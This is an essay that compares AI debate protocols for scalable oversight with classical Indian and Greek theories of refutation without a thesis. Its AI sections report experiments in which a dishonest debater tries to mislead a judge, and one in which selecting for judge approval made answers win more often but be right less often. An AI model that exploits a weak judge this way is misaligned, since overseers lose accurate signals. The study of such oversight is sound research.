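# Whether a judge can reach the truth when a debater only critiques

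## What it means for a debater only to critique

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue in front of a judge who could not settle the question alone. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Under some protocols, or sets of debate rules, each side defends its own answer. Under others, a proposer gives an answer and a critic only responds to it. Long before computers, Indian and Greek philosophers argued about whether people may attack a claim without defending one of their own.

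A small sum shows the difference between the formats. Someone asks for 17 × 24 + 38, and an AI system gives this working:

1. 17 × 20 = 340
2. 17 × 4 = 58
3. 340 + 58 = 398
4. 398 + 38 = 436

Suppose the judge can reliably check one small step of arithmetic but not the whole calculation. Line 2 is wrong, since 17 × 4 is 68, and the right total is 446.

In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, one AI argues that 17 × 24 + 38 is 436 and nobody replies. The judge sees tidy working and a confident defence, and must find the bad line unaided or take the answer on trust. In a two-answer debate, a second AI defends 446 with its own working, and the judge can compare the two and see that they first differ at line 2. In a proposer-critic debate, the second AI offers no total and only objects that line 2 must be false because 15 × 4 is already 60. The judge checks that and rejects the solution,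 though no one has given the correct total. The critic attacks a claim without defending any answer to the question in dispute, a practice called pure refutation, which Indian debate theorists knew as *vitaṇḍā*.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested two formats in which a judge model chooses between two answers. In consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. In "open" versions of both, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge in open consultancy was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen rightly or wrongly, which is a good reason to want a second speaker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the second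 speaker a critic, which assesses the proposer's solution without producing a competing one. The critic is free to agree, so it need not be an opponent and refutes the solution only when it disagrees.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate in this sense, as a way to train AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. The paper ranks tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, and the system can copy them. For harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, so a second system has to point it out. That objection may itself be mistaken, in which case someone has to explain why, and so on. A debate lets the two sides continue until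 they reach something the judge can decide.

The lower rungs have a compact notation. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge, who answers yes or no. A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*). A judge who checks a proposed answer *x* can handle any question of the form "there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes". With a second debater the form becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which reads: there is an answer *x* such that, whatever reply *y* the second debater makes, the judge still says yes. The two letters have unequal jobs. The answer *x* has to survive every reply, while *y* has only to spoil this one *x*. It may be a better answer, but it may equally be a single objection. Irving and colleagues show that longer alternations of this kind, with best play on both sides, let a judge of limited computing power decide every problem that a computer can solve in a modest amount of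 memory, however long the computer would take.

In the basic game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who won. One side's gain is the other's loss. The debate is used for training, so once the system has learned, its users can stop after the answers and skip the argument. The method depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test case by case.

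Two well-known examples of debate give the second debater different work. In one, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Both debaters propose an answer, so the judge only needs to rank pairs of destinations. In the other example, Alice states how many prime numbers there are in some enormous range, and Bob disputes her figure. The method is easier to follow with a small range, such as the numbers up to 100, which include 25 primes. Suppose the proposer wrongly counts 87 as prime and says 26. She gives 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. The critic says only that the count for the upper half is wrong. The proposer then has to split that half, giving 6 for the numbers up to 75 and 5 for those above, and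 the critic again picks the part with the error. A few rounds later they are arguing about 87 alone, and the judge can see that it is divisible by 3. The critic has won without giving a count, but it had to know enough to pick the half with the error each time.

The experiment in the same paper offers evidence on how much it matters whether a debater must commit to an answer. Two game-playing programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed it to an image classifier one pixel at a time. One program argued for the true digit, and the other tried to make the classifier get it wrong. In one version, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. In the other, it won if the classifier guessed any wrong digit, so it had no particular answer to defend. With six pixels, averaged over who moved first, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the dishonest program had to name a digit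 and 74.4% when it did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Having no answer to defend evidently helped the dishonest program a good deal, but some of the gap may arise because naming the false digit also cut the classifier's choice from ten digits to two.

### Ways to oppose an answer

A second debater who wants to oppose 436 can do several things, and each commits it to something different.

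The opposing debater can defend a rival answer, here 446, as a counter-thesis. Argumentation theorists call a dispute "mixed" when the parties take opposite standpoints on the same issue, and *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) holds that each party then has a duty to defend its own. If both 446 and the proposer's total are refuted, both debaters lose.

The critic can assert that the answer is false without giving another total or identifying a faulty line. If the proposer answers that 17 × 24 + 38 is 436, the critic can subtract 38 and point out that the result, 398, is not a multiple of 3, as 17 × 24 must be. Van Laar and Krabbe (2011), in *The burden of criticism*, call such an assertion a strong denial and count it as an opposite standpoint, unlike a weak denial ("I don't think so"), which conveys only that the critic does not expect the proposer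 to succeed. How much a strong denial settles depends on the question. After "it is not 436", every other number is still possible. If the question had been whether the total exceeds 440, denying "no" would mean answering "yes", and there would be almost no difference between a proposer-critic debate and a two-answer debate.

A critique can attack one step of the argument, as the critic did with line 2, or it can only ask, "How do you get 58?" Van Laar and Krabbe call a bare request like this a pure challenge. The questioner has asserted nothing and so cannot be wrong, but neither the proposer nor the judge gets any hint of what the trouble is. A "bound" challenge adds a reason for doubt, as in "How do you get 58, when 15 × 4 is already 60?" Van Laar and Krabbe argue that a critic who has such a reason ought to give it, even though it also shows the proposer what to answer.

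A critic who attacks a step therefore makes a small claim. If it says that line 2 is false, it is committed to the claim that 17 × 4 is not 58, but it need not have a view about the total. A local commitment is what a critic asserts by making one particular objection, and the judge can hold the critic to it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The critic names one lemma as the first mistake. The proposer replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the two narrow their dispute to one inference that the judge can follow. The critic cannot then reject the earlier theorem too, because it accepted everything before the lemma when it called the lemma the *first* mistake. Without a rule like this, a critic could lose on line 1, move on to line 3, and keep objecting until the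 judge gave up.

A true objection to line 2 does not by itself show that the total is wrong. Suppose the proposer had slipped again in line 4 and written 398 + 38 = 446. The two errors would cancel, so the answer would be correct even though the critic was right about line 2 and the argument was worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* sets out a related distinction from John Pollock about everyday reasoning, where new information can defeat good reasons. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red and someone points out that the lamps are red, the wall's appearance is no longer good evidence of its color, but the wall may still be red. The objection to line 2 is not strictly an undercutting defeater,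 since it attacks a premise instead of the link from premises to conclusion, but it also removes the support for 436 without showing that 436 is false. The argument from multiples of 3, by contrast, is a rebutting defeater because it shows that 436 is false.

### What counts as reaching the truth

A judge who correctly rejects the answer 436 has reached a truth, though a small one. In this sense, a debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right verdict on the one answer presented.

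The judge may learn more from a series of verdicts than from one. If the proposer corrects line 2 and returns with 446, and no objection to it holds up, the judge ends with the right total even though no critic defended it. How far the judge can get by rejection alone depends on the number of possible answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, one of them right, three correct rejections are enough. If the answer could be any whole number, the judge could keep rejecting wrong answers forever, and so depends on the proposer to offer a better one.

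A training method succeeds if the proposer learns to give right answers, since people will use those answers once the debates have stopped. Proposal accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, whatever the judge decides. It is separate from verdict accuracy, which is how often the judge's decision about an answer is right. Elasky and colleagues report both, since they ask whether a critic helps a judge to label answers correctly. The research group Arcadia Alignment, in a 2026 study of optimising debaters, treats proposal accuracy as the final measure and does not require verdict accuracy to follow it.

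A judge whose verdicts are often wrong can still give rewards that favour right answers. Suppose a proposer is right half the time and a harsh judge accepts 5% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet a right answer is five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training on those rewards could still push the proposer towards right answers. Selecting answers by a judge's approval can also have the opposite effect. When Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions to programming problems and selected those that a judge rated highest with no critic present, the proposer won more often but was right less often.

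Verdict accuracy alone can also mislead. If a proposer is right nine times in ten, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90% without checking anything. A default verdict (the one a judge gives when neither side has shown anything) can therefore look like good judgement if it is usually right. Elasky and colleagues guard against this by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores.

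Theorists ask for two guarantees instead of average results. Completeness means that true claims win, and soundness means that false claims lose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines both precisely for a debate in which Alice defends her work and Bob looks for flaws. Completeness requires that if the claim is correct, Alice can always win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, whatever Alice does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) combines the two in one condition, that the honest side can always force the correct outcome. Some protocols give weaker guarantees. In one result from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false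 one with probability at most 2/5, a gap that repeated debates can widen.

Soundness and completeness are each worthless alone, since a judge can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. When the critic defends no answer, the two properties also require different things. Soundness requires a critic who can find the flaw in a false claim, while completeness requires a judge whom no objection, however forceful, can persuade to reject a true one. Both properties guarantee only what an honest debater *can* do, so they do not protect a proposer who argues badly. The solution with two cancelling errors could lose despite its correct total without violating either property.

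Opinions differ on whether pure refutation can meet these standards. Some hold that a refuter needs no thesis, because it is enough to show that a claim fails on its proponent's own premises. Others hold that a refuter must also prove something, since an objection is itself a claim and needs support. A third view is that refutation is enough when the rules expose every step to checking, because a false answer must then eventually rest on a small false claim that the judge can recognise.

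## The view that a refuter needs no thesis

The best-known statement of this view is a single verse by Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist philosopher who lived in India around 150–250 CE. Nāgārjuna taught that all things are "empty", meaning that nothing has own-being (*svabhāva*), the capacity to exist without depending on causes, parts or a mind that conceives of it. His *Vigrahavyāvartanī*, or "Dispelling of Debates", has seventy verses and his own commentary on them. The first twenty verses give an opponent's objections and the rest answer them.

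The opponent begins with a dilemma. If all things are empty, then the statement "all things are empty" is empty too, and the opponent thinks an empty statement cannot refute anything, just as non-existent water cannot wet anything. If the statement is not empty, then at least one thing is not empty and the thesis is false. Nāgārjuna might compare himself to someone who calls out "Don't make a sound!", using a sound to prevent sounds. The opponent would answer that the call for silence exists and the empty statement does not. Nāgārjuna also cannot reply that the objection must then be empty and powerless too, because the difficulty arises only for someone who says that all things are empty, and the opponent never said that.

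Nāgārjuna grants that his statement is empty but denies that this makes it powerless, because "empty" means dependent, not non-existent. Westerhoff, in *The no-thesis view*, compares the statement to a key in a film, which can open a door in the film although it is not a real key. This answer seems sufficient, but in verse 29 Nāgārjuna adds that the fault would be his if he had a thesis. He continues, "But I do not have a thesis, thus there is no fault of mine" (translated by Kania, 2024, in *Nāgārjuna’s No-Thesis Statement (Vigraha-vyāvartanī 29) as an Absurd Consequence Revisited*).

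Nāgārjuna's claim to have no thesis is puzzling, because his book is full of them. Five verses earlier, he says he has not abandoned his position, and Kania shows that he uses the words for "position" and "thesis" interchangeably. He can hardly mean that he has put forward nothing at all.

Westerhoff sorts the interpretations of the verse into three kinds. On the "transcendent" reading, Nāgārjuna points to a reality that no words or concepts can capture. On the "argumentational" reading, he is telling debaters always to refute opponents by reducing their views to absurdity and never to adopt a thesis themselves. Westerhoff prefers the "semantic" reading, on which Nāgārjuna does have theses, but none that describe a ready-made world of objects independent of human minds. Someone who says the average man has 2.4 children is not claiming that a man somewhere has four-tenths of a child. On this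 reading, Nāgārjuna wants all his statements, including the statement that everything is empty, to be taken in a similarly undemanding way.

Kania objects that an opponent in a real debate would at once have asked what Nāgārjuna meant, and that Nāgārjuna's own commentary gives no hint of a special kind of thesis. Other scholars take the verse to mean that theses do not exist at the level of ultimate truth, which Kania likens to losing a debate and then announcing that debates do not really exist. Kania instead reads Nāgārjuna as answering the opponent on the opponent's own terms. The opponent insists that "empty" means non-existent. If so, Nāgārjuna's thesis does not exist either, and a thesis that does not exist cannot have a fault. Nāgārjuna replies in the same tone in verse 63, where he denies that he denies anything.

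Only the argumentational reading makes the verse a defence of pure refutation as a policy, and the surrounding verses give that reading little support. Nāgārjuna spends the whole book defending a general claim about all things. Kania, following the Sanskrit scholar Eli Franco, notes that the opponent is the one who attacks without defending an alternative. Readers can hardly tell from the objections what the opponent believes. Nāgārjuna's way of arguing is better evidence than the verse for the view that a refuter needs no thesis.

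### How a prasaṅga works

A *prasaṅga* is an argument that draws an unwelcome consequence from the opponent's own premises. It resembles a mathematical reductio ad absurdum, except that the person using it can stop at the absurdity and leave the opponent to resolve it, without going on to assert, as a mathematician would, that the original claim is false.

Nāgārjuna's attack on the means of knowledge (*pramāṇa*) is a good example. His opponent recognises four (perception, inference, analogy and testimony) and holds that they establish everything else we know. *Śrīharṣa on Knowledge and Justification* (Timalsina, 2016) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

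1. Nāgārjuna borrows the opponent's premise that a means of knowledge must establish whatever we claim to know.
2. He asks what establishes the means of knowledge.
3. If the opponent answers "nothing", then we can accept some things without a means of knowledge, and the premise is gone.
4. If the opponent answers "other means of knowledge", the same question arises about those, and so on without end.
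5. If the opponent answers that they establish themselves, as a fire lights itself up along with the room, Nāgārjuna replies that a fire is never dark to begin with. He adds that a fire able to act on itself would also burn itself.

Nāgārjuna does not need a theory of knowledge for any of this. The opponent accepts *A* and *B* and rejects *C*. The refuter shows that *A* and *B* together lead to *C*, and has to commit only to that inference. The opponent must now give up *A* or *B*, or accept *C*, and the refuter need not care which. The critic who objected to 17 × 4 = 58 because 15 × 4 is already 60 argued in much the same way.

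This is the strongest argument for the view that a refuter needs no thesis. If every premise comes from the other side, it seems unfair to ask the refuter to prove any of them. But in practice a refuter seldom takes every premise from the opponent. Step 4 works only against someone who agrees that an endless regress is unacceptable, and the remarks about fire in step 5 are Nāgārjuna's own, so he would have to defend them if the opponent disagreed.

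A prasaṅga fails if one of its premises does not belong to the opponent. Kania shows that the dilemma at the start of the *Vigrahavyāvartanī* is itself a prasaṅga and fails for this reason. The opponent borrows Nāgārjuna's premise that all things are empty, but adds the premise that whatever is empty does not exist, which Nāgārjuna never held. Kania observes that in much of the exchange, each side denies making the claims the other attributes to it. Anyone judging such a debate has to settle what the proposer holds before deciding whether the refutation succeeds. That is quick to settle for a line of arithmetic, but scholars still disagree about what Nāgārjuna held.

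### Denying a claim without putting another in its place

A refuter who borrows every premise may still seem to end up with a thesis, since denying one view looks like affirming another. Indian authors answered this by distinguishing two kinds of negation. A *paryudāsa*, or implicative negation, rules something out and implies something else in its place, while a *prasajya* negation only rules something out.

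*Negation Phenomena*, on the website Study Buddhism, uses a tablecloth to explain the difference between implicative and non-implicative negation. "That object on the table is not a tablecloth" is implicative because it also conveys that something else is on the table. The non-implicative "There is no tablecloth on the table" only denies that a tablecloth is there, so the table may be bare or covered with books.

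Buddhist writers insisted that listeners should not read a further claim into a bare denial. *Contradiction, Negation, and the Catuṣkoṭi* quotes two sixth-century examples. Bhāviveka points out that someone who says "not white silk" denies that the silk is white but does not say that it is black, red or yellow. Dharmapāla's example is the command "do not drink alcohol", which does not tell anyone to drink something else. The philosopher Candrakīrti, commenting on Nāgārjuna, tells of a shopkeeper who says he has nothing to sell and a customer who asks to buy some of that nothing. In Candrakīrti's view, people who treat emptiness as one more doctrine make the same mistake.

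Sometimes a bare denial is the only correct reply. Westerhoff uses the example "the number seven is not yellow". The sentence is true if the speaker means only that it is not the case that seven is yellow, but if the speaker means that seven is some other colour, it is as muddled as the claim that seven is yellow. Suppose two debaters are asked what colour the number seven is, and the rules require each to defend an answer. One says yellow, the other says blue, and neither can tell the judge that the question is a bad one. Nāgārjuna thought many questions about what things are in themselves were of this sort. A rule that every refuter must supply a counter-thesis would have forced him to say something he believed to be false.

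The distinction frees the refuter from having to offer a rival answer, but a bare denial can still be wrong. Someone who says there is no tablecloth on the table when there is one is mistaken, even if they don't suggest what else might be there. *Contradiction, Negation, and the Catuṣkoṭi* goes further and advises against treating Dharmapāla's bare denials as true or false at all. That would remove the risk of error, but a judge could then assess only whether the opponent's view survived.

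### Śrīharṣa on what debaters must agree on

Even if a refuter needs neither premises nor a rival answer, philosophers of the Nyāya school, who specialised in logic and the rules of debate, thought that the refuter had to accept the means of knowledge before starting. They felt that someone who doubts that we can learn anything from perception and inference should not offer arguments, just as someone who rejects all laws should not go to court.

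Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century poet and philosopher in northern India, answers this demand at the start of *The Sweets of Refutation*. *Three Formulations of Cognitive Skepticism* (2021) groups him with Nāgārjuna and the materialist Jayarāśi as an expert in *vitaṇḍā*, or pure refutation. He asks why a debater should have to accept the means of knowledge in advance and considers four possible reasons, which Timalsina reconstructs.

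One possible reason that debaters must accept the means of knowledge is that debate and the means of knowledge always go together. Śrīharṣa replies that Nāgārjuna and Jayarāśi debated without accepting them. If his opponents say that those were not real debates, it makes no sense that they worked so hard to refute what was said in them.

Another argument is that the means of knowledge cause debate, and an effect can't exist without its cause. Śrīharṣa finds this circular, because his opponents infer that the means of knowledge exist from the fact that people debate, when the dispute is about whether those means exist and whether they can establish anything.

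His opponents might also appeal to custom, since debaters generally accept the means of knowledge. But custom shows only that people use them, not that they are valid.

Finally, his opponents might say that it is absurd to win a debate without accepting the system that makes winning possible. Śrīharṣa answers that he follows the same procedures as everyone else while staying neutral about whether the means of knowledge are ultimately real. His opponents have not proved the procedures valid either, so if the procedures produce results for them, they also produce results for him. Granoff (1978), in *The Introduction to the Khaṇḍanakhaṇḍakhādya*, describes this as Śrīharṣa's method throughout the opening section, where he turns each objection round until it shows that the objector holds the opposite view.

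In Śrīharṣa's view, the parties need only agree on the rules beforehand (*samayabandha*). The *History of Indian Philosophy* adds that debaters, as he describes them, begin as if they did not yet need to ask whether proofs are ultimately valid. An umpire watches the debate, and the winner is the debater who, in the umpire's judgement, has kept to the agreed rules.

This seems right. Two people can argue about whether 17 × 4 is 58 without agreeing on what numbers are, or on why anyone should trust arithmetic. But it makes the result of a debate depend heavily on the rules and the umpire. Śrīharṣa's umpire decides who has kept the rules, and a debater who keeps them may still be wrong unless the rules exclude bad arguments. Śrīharṣa himself gives a reason for caution. If two debaters and a witness find no contradiction in a claim, he says, that shows only that they have found none so far. They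 or someone else may find one later.

Śrīharṣa's refutations of particular definitions show how little a refuter may need to assert. Udayana, a leading Nyāya philosopher, had defined knowledge as awareness of the truth that does not come from memory. Śrīharṣa imagines a bookmaker who holds five shells in a closed fist and asks a gambler how many there are. The gambler says five on a hunch. He is aware of a truth, and not through memory, yet nobody would say that he knew it. In a similar case, a traveller mistakes mist on a distant hill for smoke and infers that there is a fire. There happens to be one, but the traveller does not know it.

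The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* explains that these objections rely on standards his opponents also accept. A definition should cover every case of the thing defined and nothing else, avoid circularity, and name a single property that all the cases have in common. Śrīharṣa offers no definition of knowledge to replace the ones he attacks, and he doubts that a satisfactory one exists. But he relies on the judgement that a lucky guess is not knowledge, a local commitment that an umpire can assess without a theory of knowledge.

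### Arcesilaus and Carneades

Greek philosophers came to a similar practice in a different way. Arcesilaus took over Plato's Academy in Athens around 268 BC and turned it towards scepticism, and Carneades led it about a century later. Neither left any writings, so most of what we know about them comes from Cicero, a Roman statesman who had studied with a later head of the Academy, and Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of the Roman period.

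Cicero reports in *On Ends* that Arcesilaus told visitors not to ask him questions but to say what they thought. He then argued against their views, and they defended them for as long as they could. In effect, the visitor was the proposer and Arcesilaus the critic. Cicero adds that by his time, the visitor stated a view and then sat silent through a long speech against it.

Arcesilaus's most famous argument was against the Stoics, who held that some impressions are so clear and distinctive that they could not be false, and that a wise person assents to nothing less certain. Arcesilaus argued that for any true impression there could be a false one exactly like it. Later Academics illustrated this with eggs and identical twins. If he was right, then by the Stoics' own standard a wise person will never assent to anything. This works much like a prasaṅga, since it draws a conclusion unwelcome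 to the Stoics from their own standard of wisdom. But it also relies on the claim about indistinguishable impressions, which the Stoics disputed for generations.

Cicero writes in the *Academica* that Arcesilaus thought nothing was more shameful than assenting to a claim before knowing it was true. Arcesilaus argued against everyone's opinions to help his listeners avoid this, and he led most of them away from their own. Once they saw that the reasons on each side had equal weight, they found it easier to withhold assent from both.

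Arcesilaus's method suits a teacher who wants people to suspend judgement, but it does not help a judge who has to accept or reject an answer. He argued against whatever his visitors said, true or false, so his audience could learn nothing from the fact that he objected. They could learn only from how well the visitor's defence held up. If Arcesilaus was good enough to match any case, true claims would have ended as evenly balanced as false ones.

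Carneades became famous for arguing both sides. In 155 BC the Athenians sent him to Rome as an ambassador, where he reportedly spoke in favour of justice on one day and against it on the next. Some historians doubt that the speeches took place. In the version that survives through Cicero and the Christian writer Lactantius, Carneades argues against justice by asking what a just man would do after a shipwreck if a weaker man had hold of the only plank. He also says that if the Romans gave back everything they had taken, they would have to go back to living in huts. Lactantius says that Carneades wanted to show that the defenders of justice had no secure argument for it, and did not think justice itself deserved blame.

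Carneades treated the gods in the same way. Sextus reports the argument that if Zeus is a god, so is his brother Poseidon, and if the sea is divine, so is a great river, then every river, then every stream. But nobody worships every stream. Cicero insists that Carneades meant to show that the Stoics had explained nothing about the gods, not to abolish them. Listeners were supposed to think less of the Stoics' argument but draw no conclusion about what it had tried to prove.

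A debater who argues both sides does more than refute. When Carneades spoke for justice, he defended a thesis that an opponent could have attacked, whether or not he believed it. "Having no thesis" can mean believing nothing on the question or defending nothing in the debate. When he gave that speech, Carneades had no thesis in the first sense at most.

The Stoics complained that people who never assent could not act. Carneades replied that they can follow whatever impressions are persuasive, and test them more carefully when more is at stake. Sextus gives the example of a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He turns back and sees that it is not moving. But snakes lie still when they are cold, so he prods it with a stick. When it still does not move, he accepts that it is not a snake. The man reaches a verdict by checking one claim several times,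 which is much closer to what a judge needs than a balance of equal reasons.

Carneades's own followers disagreed about whether he believed this account or had only put it forward to answer the Stoics. His pupil Clitomachus compared him to Hercules for driving assent out of people's minds like a wild beast. Clitomachus also admitted that he had never been able to find out which view of the goal of life Carneades approved of. When a speaker in the *Academica* demands to know why the Academics hide their opinions, he is told that listeners should be guided by reason and not by authority.

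### What these authors promised

Nāgārjuna aimed to remove false views. He writes in his main work that the Buddhas taught emptiness as the relinquishing of all views, and that people who make a view of emptiness are incurable. In the *Vigrahavyāvartanī* he says that his statement can destroy somebody's belief in the own-being of things, but not the own-being itself, since things never had any. Dharmapāla says more explicitly that he sets up a thesis provisionally to break other people's attachment to theirs, and drops it once the attachment has gone, like a doctor who prescribes whatever the illness requires. Both thought the views they attacked were false, so by their standards anyone who gave up such a view had come closer to the truth. But they aimed to cure the person who held the view, and did not offer a third party a way to tell true theses from false ones.

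Śrīharṣa claimed even less for argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to show that every philosophical argument has an equally persuasive counterargument, and that rational inquiry therefore settles nothing. He advises his opponents to put their faith in the Upaniṣads, the Hindu scriptures which teach that everything is one with the self, and says that a hundred arguments could not refute the awareness these scriptures produce. His refutations are meant to remove obstacles to that faith, though he says his opponents may also use them against one another. Timalsina disagrees, holding that for both Śrīharṣa and Nāgārjuna, dialectical reasoning confirms the ultimate truth. Śrīharṣa's words support the encyclopedia's reading, since he tells his opponents that the truth will come to them slowly, after faith, as their minds become free of ordinary thoughts.

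Arcesilaus offered suspended judgement, and so did Carneades if Clitomachus understood him correctly. Cicero is the only one of these writers who promises that the procedure itself leads towards the truth. He writes in the *Academica* that the Academics argue in order to draw out something either true or as close to the truth as possible. But he means speaking on both sides of a question and listening to both, so his promise does not cover a debate in which one side only attacks.

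## The view that a refuter must also prove something

The Nyāya philosophers, whose demands Śrīharṣa refused to meet, thought that a debater must prove something as well as attack. Their founding text, the *Nyāyasūtra*, dates from about the first or second century and consists of terse statements called sūtras. Vātsyāyana wrote the oldest surviving commentary on it, probably in the fourth century, and Uddyotakara later wrote a commentary on Vātsyāyana's.

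### Three kinds of debate

The *Nyāyasūtra*, as described in *Parley, Reason and Rejoinder* (Prets 2003), defines three kinds of debate, which differ in what the second speaker has to prove and in what both speakers may do to win. In *vāda*, or discussion, two speakers take opposite positions on one question. Each proves their own position and criticises the other's by recognised means of knowledge, and neither may contradict the doctrines of their own school. In *jalpa*, or disputation, both speakers again prove opposite positions, but they may also quibble over words, make rejoinders that rest on a mere likeness or difference, and catch each other out on technical faults. *Vitaṇḍā* is a disputation in which one speaker proves a position and the other only attacks it. *Nyaya philosophy* (Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya 1967) translates the name as "destructive criticism", and others prefer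 "wrangling".

A full proof had five parts. A debater might claim that sound is not eternal, give the reason that it comes into being directly after an effort, and offer the example of a pot, which also comes into being after an effort and is not eternal. The debater would then apply the example to sound and restate the claim as a conclusion.

Debaters could also lose on procedure. The *Nyāyasūtra* lists 22 "points of defeat", including changing the subject, leaving out part of a proof, running out of things to say, and failing to restate an opponent's claim that the audience has understood and heard three times. Another was overlooking an opponent's fault, so even a critic with no thesis could lose. Jayanta Bhaṭṭa, a Kashmiri philosopher of about the ninth century, thought that some of these faults should not decide a discussion held to find the truth. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate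 Discourse* (Keating 2021) explains that Jayanta did not count a moment's embarrassment as a defeat. He wanted debaters to point out each other's accidental slips, but only so that they could correct the argument and continue.

The *Nyāyasūtra* justifies disputation and wrangling as ways to protect a truth already found, like the thorny branches that people put round seedlings. Sudo, in *Qualities of a Good Debater in the Ancient Indian Argumentation Theory*, translates a story that Jayanta tells in their defence. An arrogant stranger sneers at logic in front of a teacher's pupils and unsettles them, and the teacher cannot call the proper proof to mind. If he says nothing, the pupils will think that their famous teacher has lost, and other people will stop trusting the right path. Jayanta concludes that the teacher may use even dishonest arguments to silence the stranger. The seventh-century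 Buddhist logician Dharmakīrti rejected this defence and accepted only honest discussion.

Jayanta's defence works only if the teacher is right. The same tricks would also work for a teacher whose doctrine was false, so they don't help a listener decide whom to believe. Uddyotakara thought that debaters who want profit, honour and fame need judges, while a teacher and a pupil do not. Later writers asked for an odd number of judges, at least three, who were accepted by both sides and could remember and explain what each side had said.

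### A debate in which neither side proves anything

The *Nyāyasūtra* also contains a model of how a debate can go wrong. According to one commentator, its purpose was to show students what to avoid. Following Vātsyāyana's interpretation, Prets reconstructs it in six steps:

1. The proposer argues that sound is not eternal because it comes into being directly after an effort, like a pot.
2. The critic objects that an effort can also reveal something that was there all along, so sound might be eternal after all.
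3. The proposer replies that this objection is just as inconclusive.
4. The critic says that the reply has the same fault.
5. The proposer says that the critic has now admitted the fault in the original objection.
6. The critic says that the proposer had already made the same kind of admission in step 3.

Vātsyāyana concludes that neither side has established anything. He blames step 3, where the proposer should have given a reason to prefer one explanation to the other. If speaking only revealed a sound that already existed, something must have kept everyone from hearing it before. Had the proposer made this point, Vātsyāyana says, the original claim would have stood. Prets adds that the critic's objection was proper and that the trouble came from the proposer's inability to meet it. The objection showed what the proposer's argument lacked, even though the critic defended no proof that sound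 is eternal.

An early Buddhist debate manual, the *Upāyahṛdaya*, has a very similar exchange. The proposer argues that the self is eternal because nobody produced it, unlike a pot. The critic only raises a doubt. The proposer protests that anyone could raise such a doubt about any metaphysical claim, but the critic wins because the proposer's example was supposed to remove doubts and didn't. In effect, Vātsyāyana's default verdict is that both positions are unproved, while the manual's is that the proposer loses. A listener can't learn from either verdict whether sound or the self is eternal.

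### Vātsyāyana's dilemma

In his best-known argument against pure refuters, Vātsyāyana asks what such a refuter is trying to achieve. If the refuter names a purpose, he accepts something as his position and is no longer a pure refuter. If he has no purpose, he is neither an ordinary person nor an inquirer, and nobody needs to listen to him.

The refuter might answer that he only wants to show what is wrong with his opponent's view. Vātsyāyana replies that the refuter must then accept that someone shows it, someone learns it, there is a means of showing it, and there is something to show. If he accepts all this, he has a position again, and if he doesn't, his statement of purpose is meaningless.

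This argument infers, without enough support, that a critic who accepts something has a position in the debate. A critic who says that 17 × 4 is not 58 accepts that there is a judge to persuade and that multiplication is a good way to check, but neither belief is an answer to 17 × 4. Vātsyāyana has shown that nobody can refute anything without some commitments. That is awkward for refuters who claim to have none, but they still need not defend a counter-thesis. The question about the critic's purpose matters even less to a listener, since a critic who objects out of spite may still be right about line 2.

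A related Nyāya argument concerns the inferences that a refuter relies on. The Bengali scholar Phaṇibhūṣaṇa Tarkavāgīśa, whose explanations Chattopadhyaya and Gangopadhyaya include, takes up the kind of regress that Nāgārjuna raised about the means of knowledge. The Nyāya answer is that an inference can establish the means of knowledge, and that this inference needs checking only where someone really doubts it. A person who finds an unsigned letter, for example, infers without hesitation that somebody wrote it. Phaṇibhūṣaṇa adds that even sceptics have to argue for their position, so they must treat some inference of their own as needing no further support. This is an objection to a critic who attacks all inference at once, because a listener who was persuaded would have no reason to trust the critic's argument either. It does not apply to a critic who attacks a single inference and relies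 on others.

Uddyotakara made a milder claim. The sūtra says that *vitaṇḍā* lacks the *proof* of a counter-position, and he took this to mean that the refuter has a thesis but does not defend it. Jayanta agreed and, as Keating reports, compared the two positions to a pair of hands. Speaking of "the one hand" implies the other, and attacking a position implies its opposite, even though the attacker has given no support for it.

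Uddyotakara and Jayanta's view fits some critics. If the question is whether sound is eternal, a critic who denies that it is not eternal implies that it is. A listener who sees the proposer's case fail may then believe that sound is eternal, although nobody has argued for it. The critic has persuaded the listener without the risk of defending a thesis. But the view does not fit a critic who says only that the proposer's reason is inadequate. That critic implies that the question is still open, and needs no proof beyond the objection itself.

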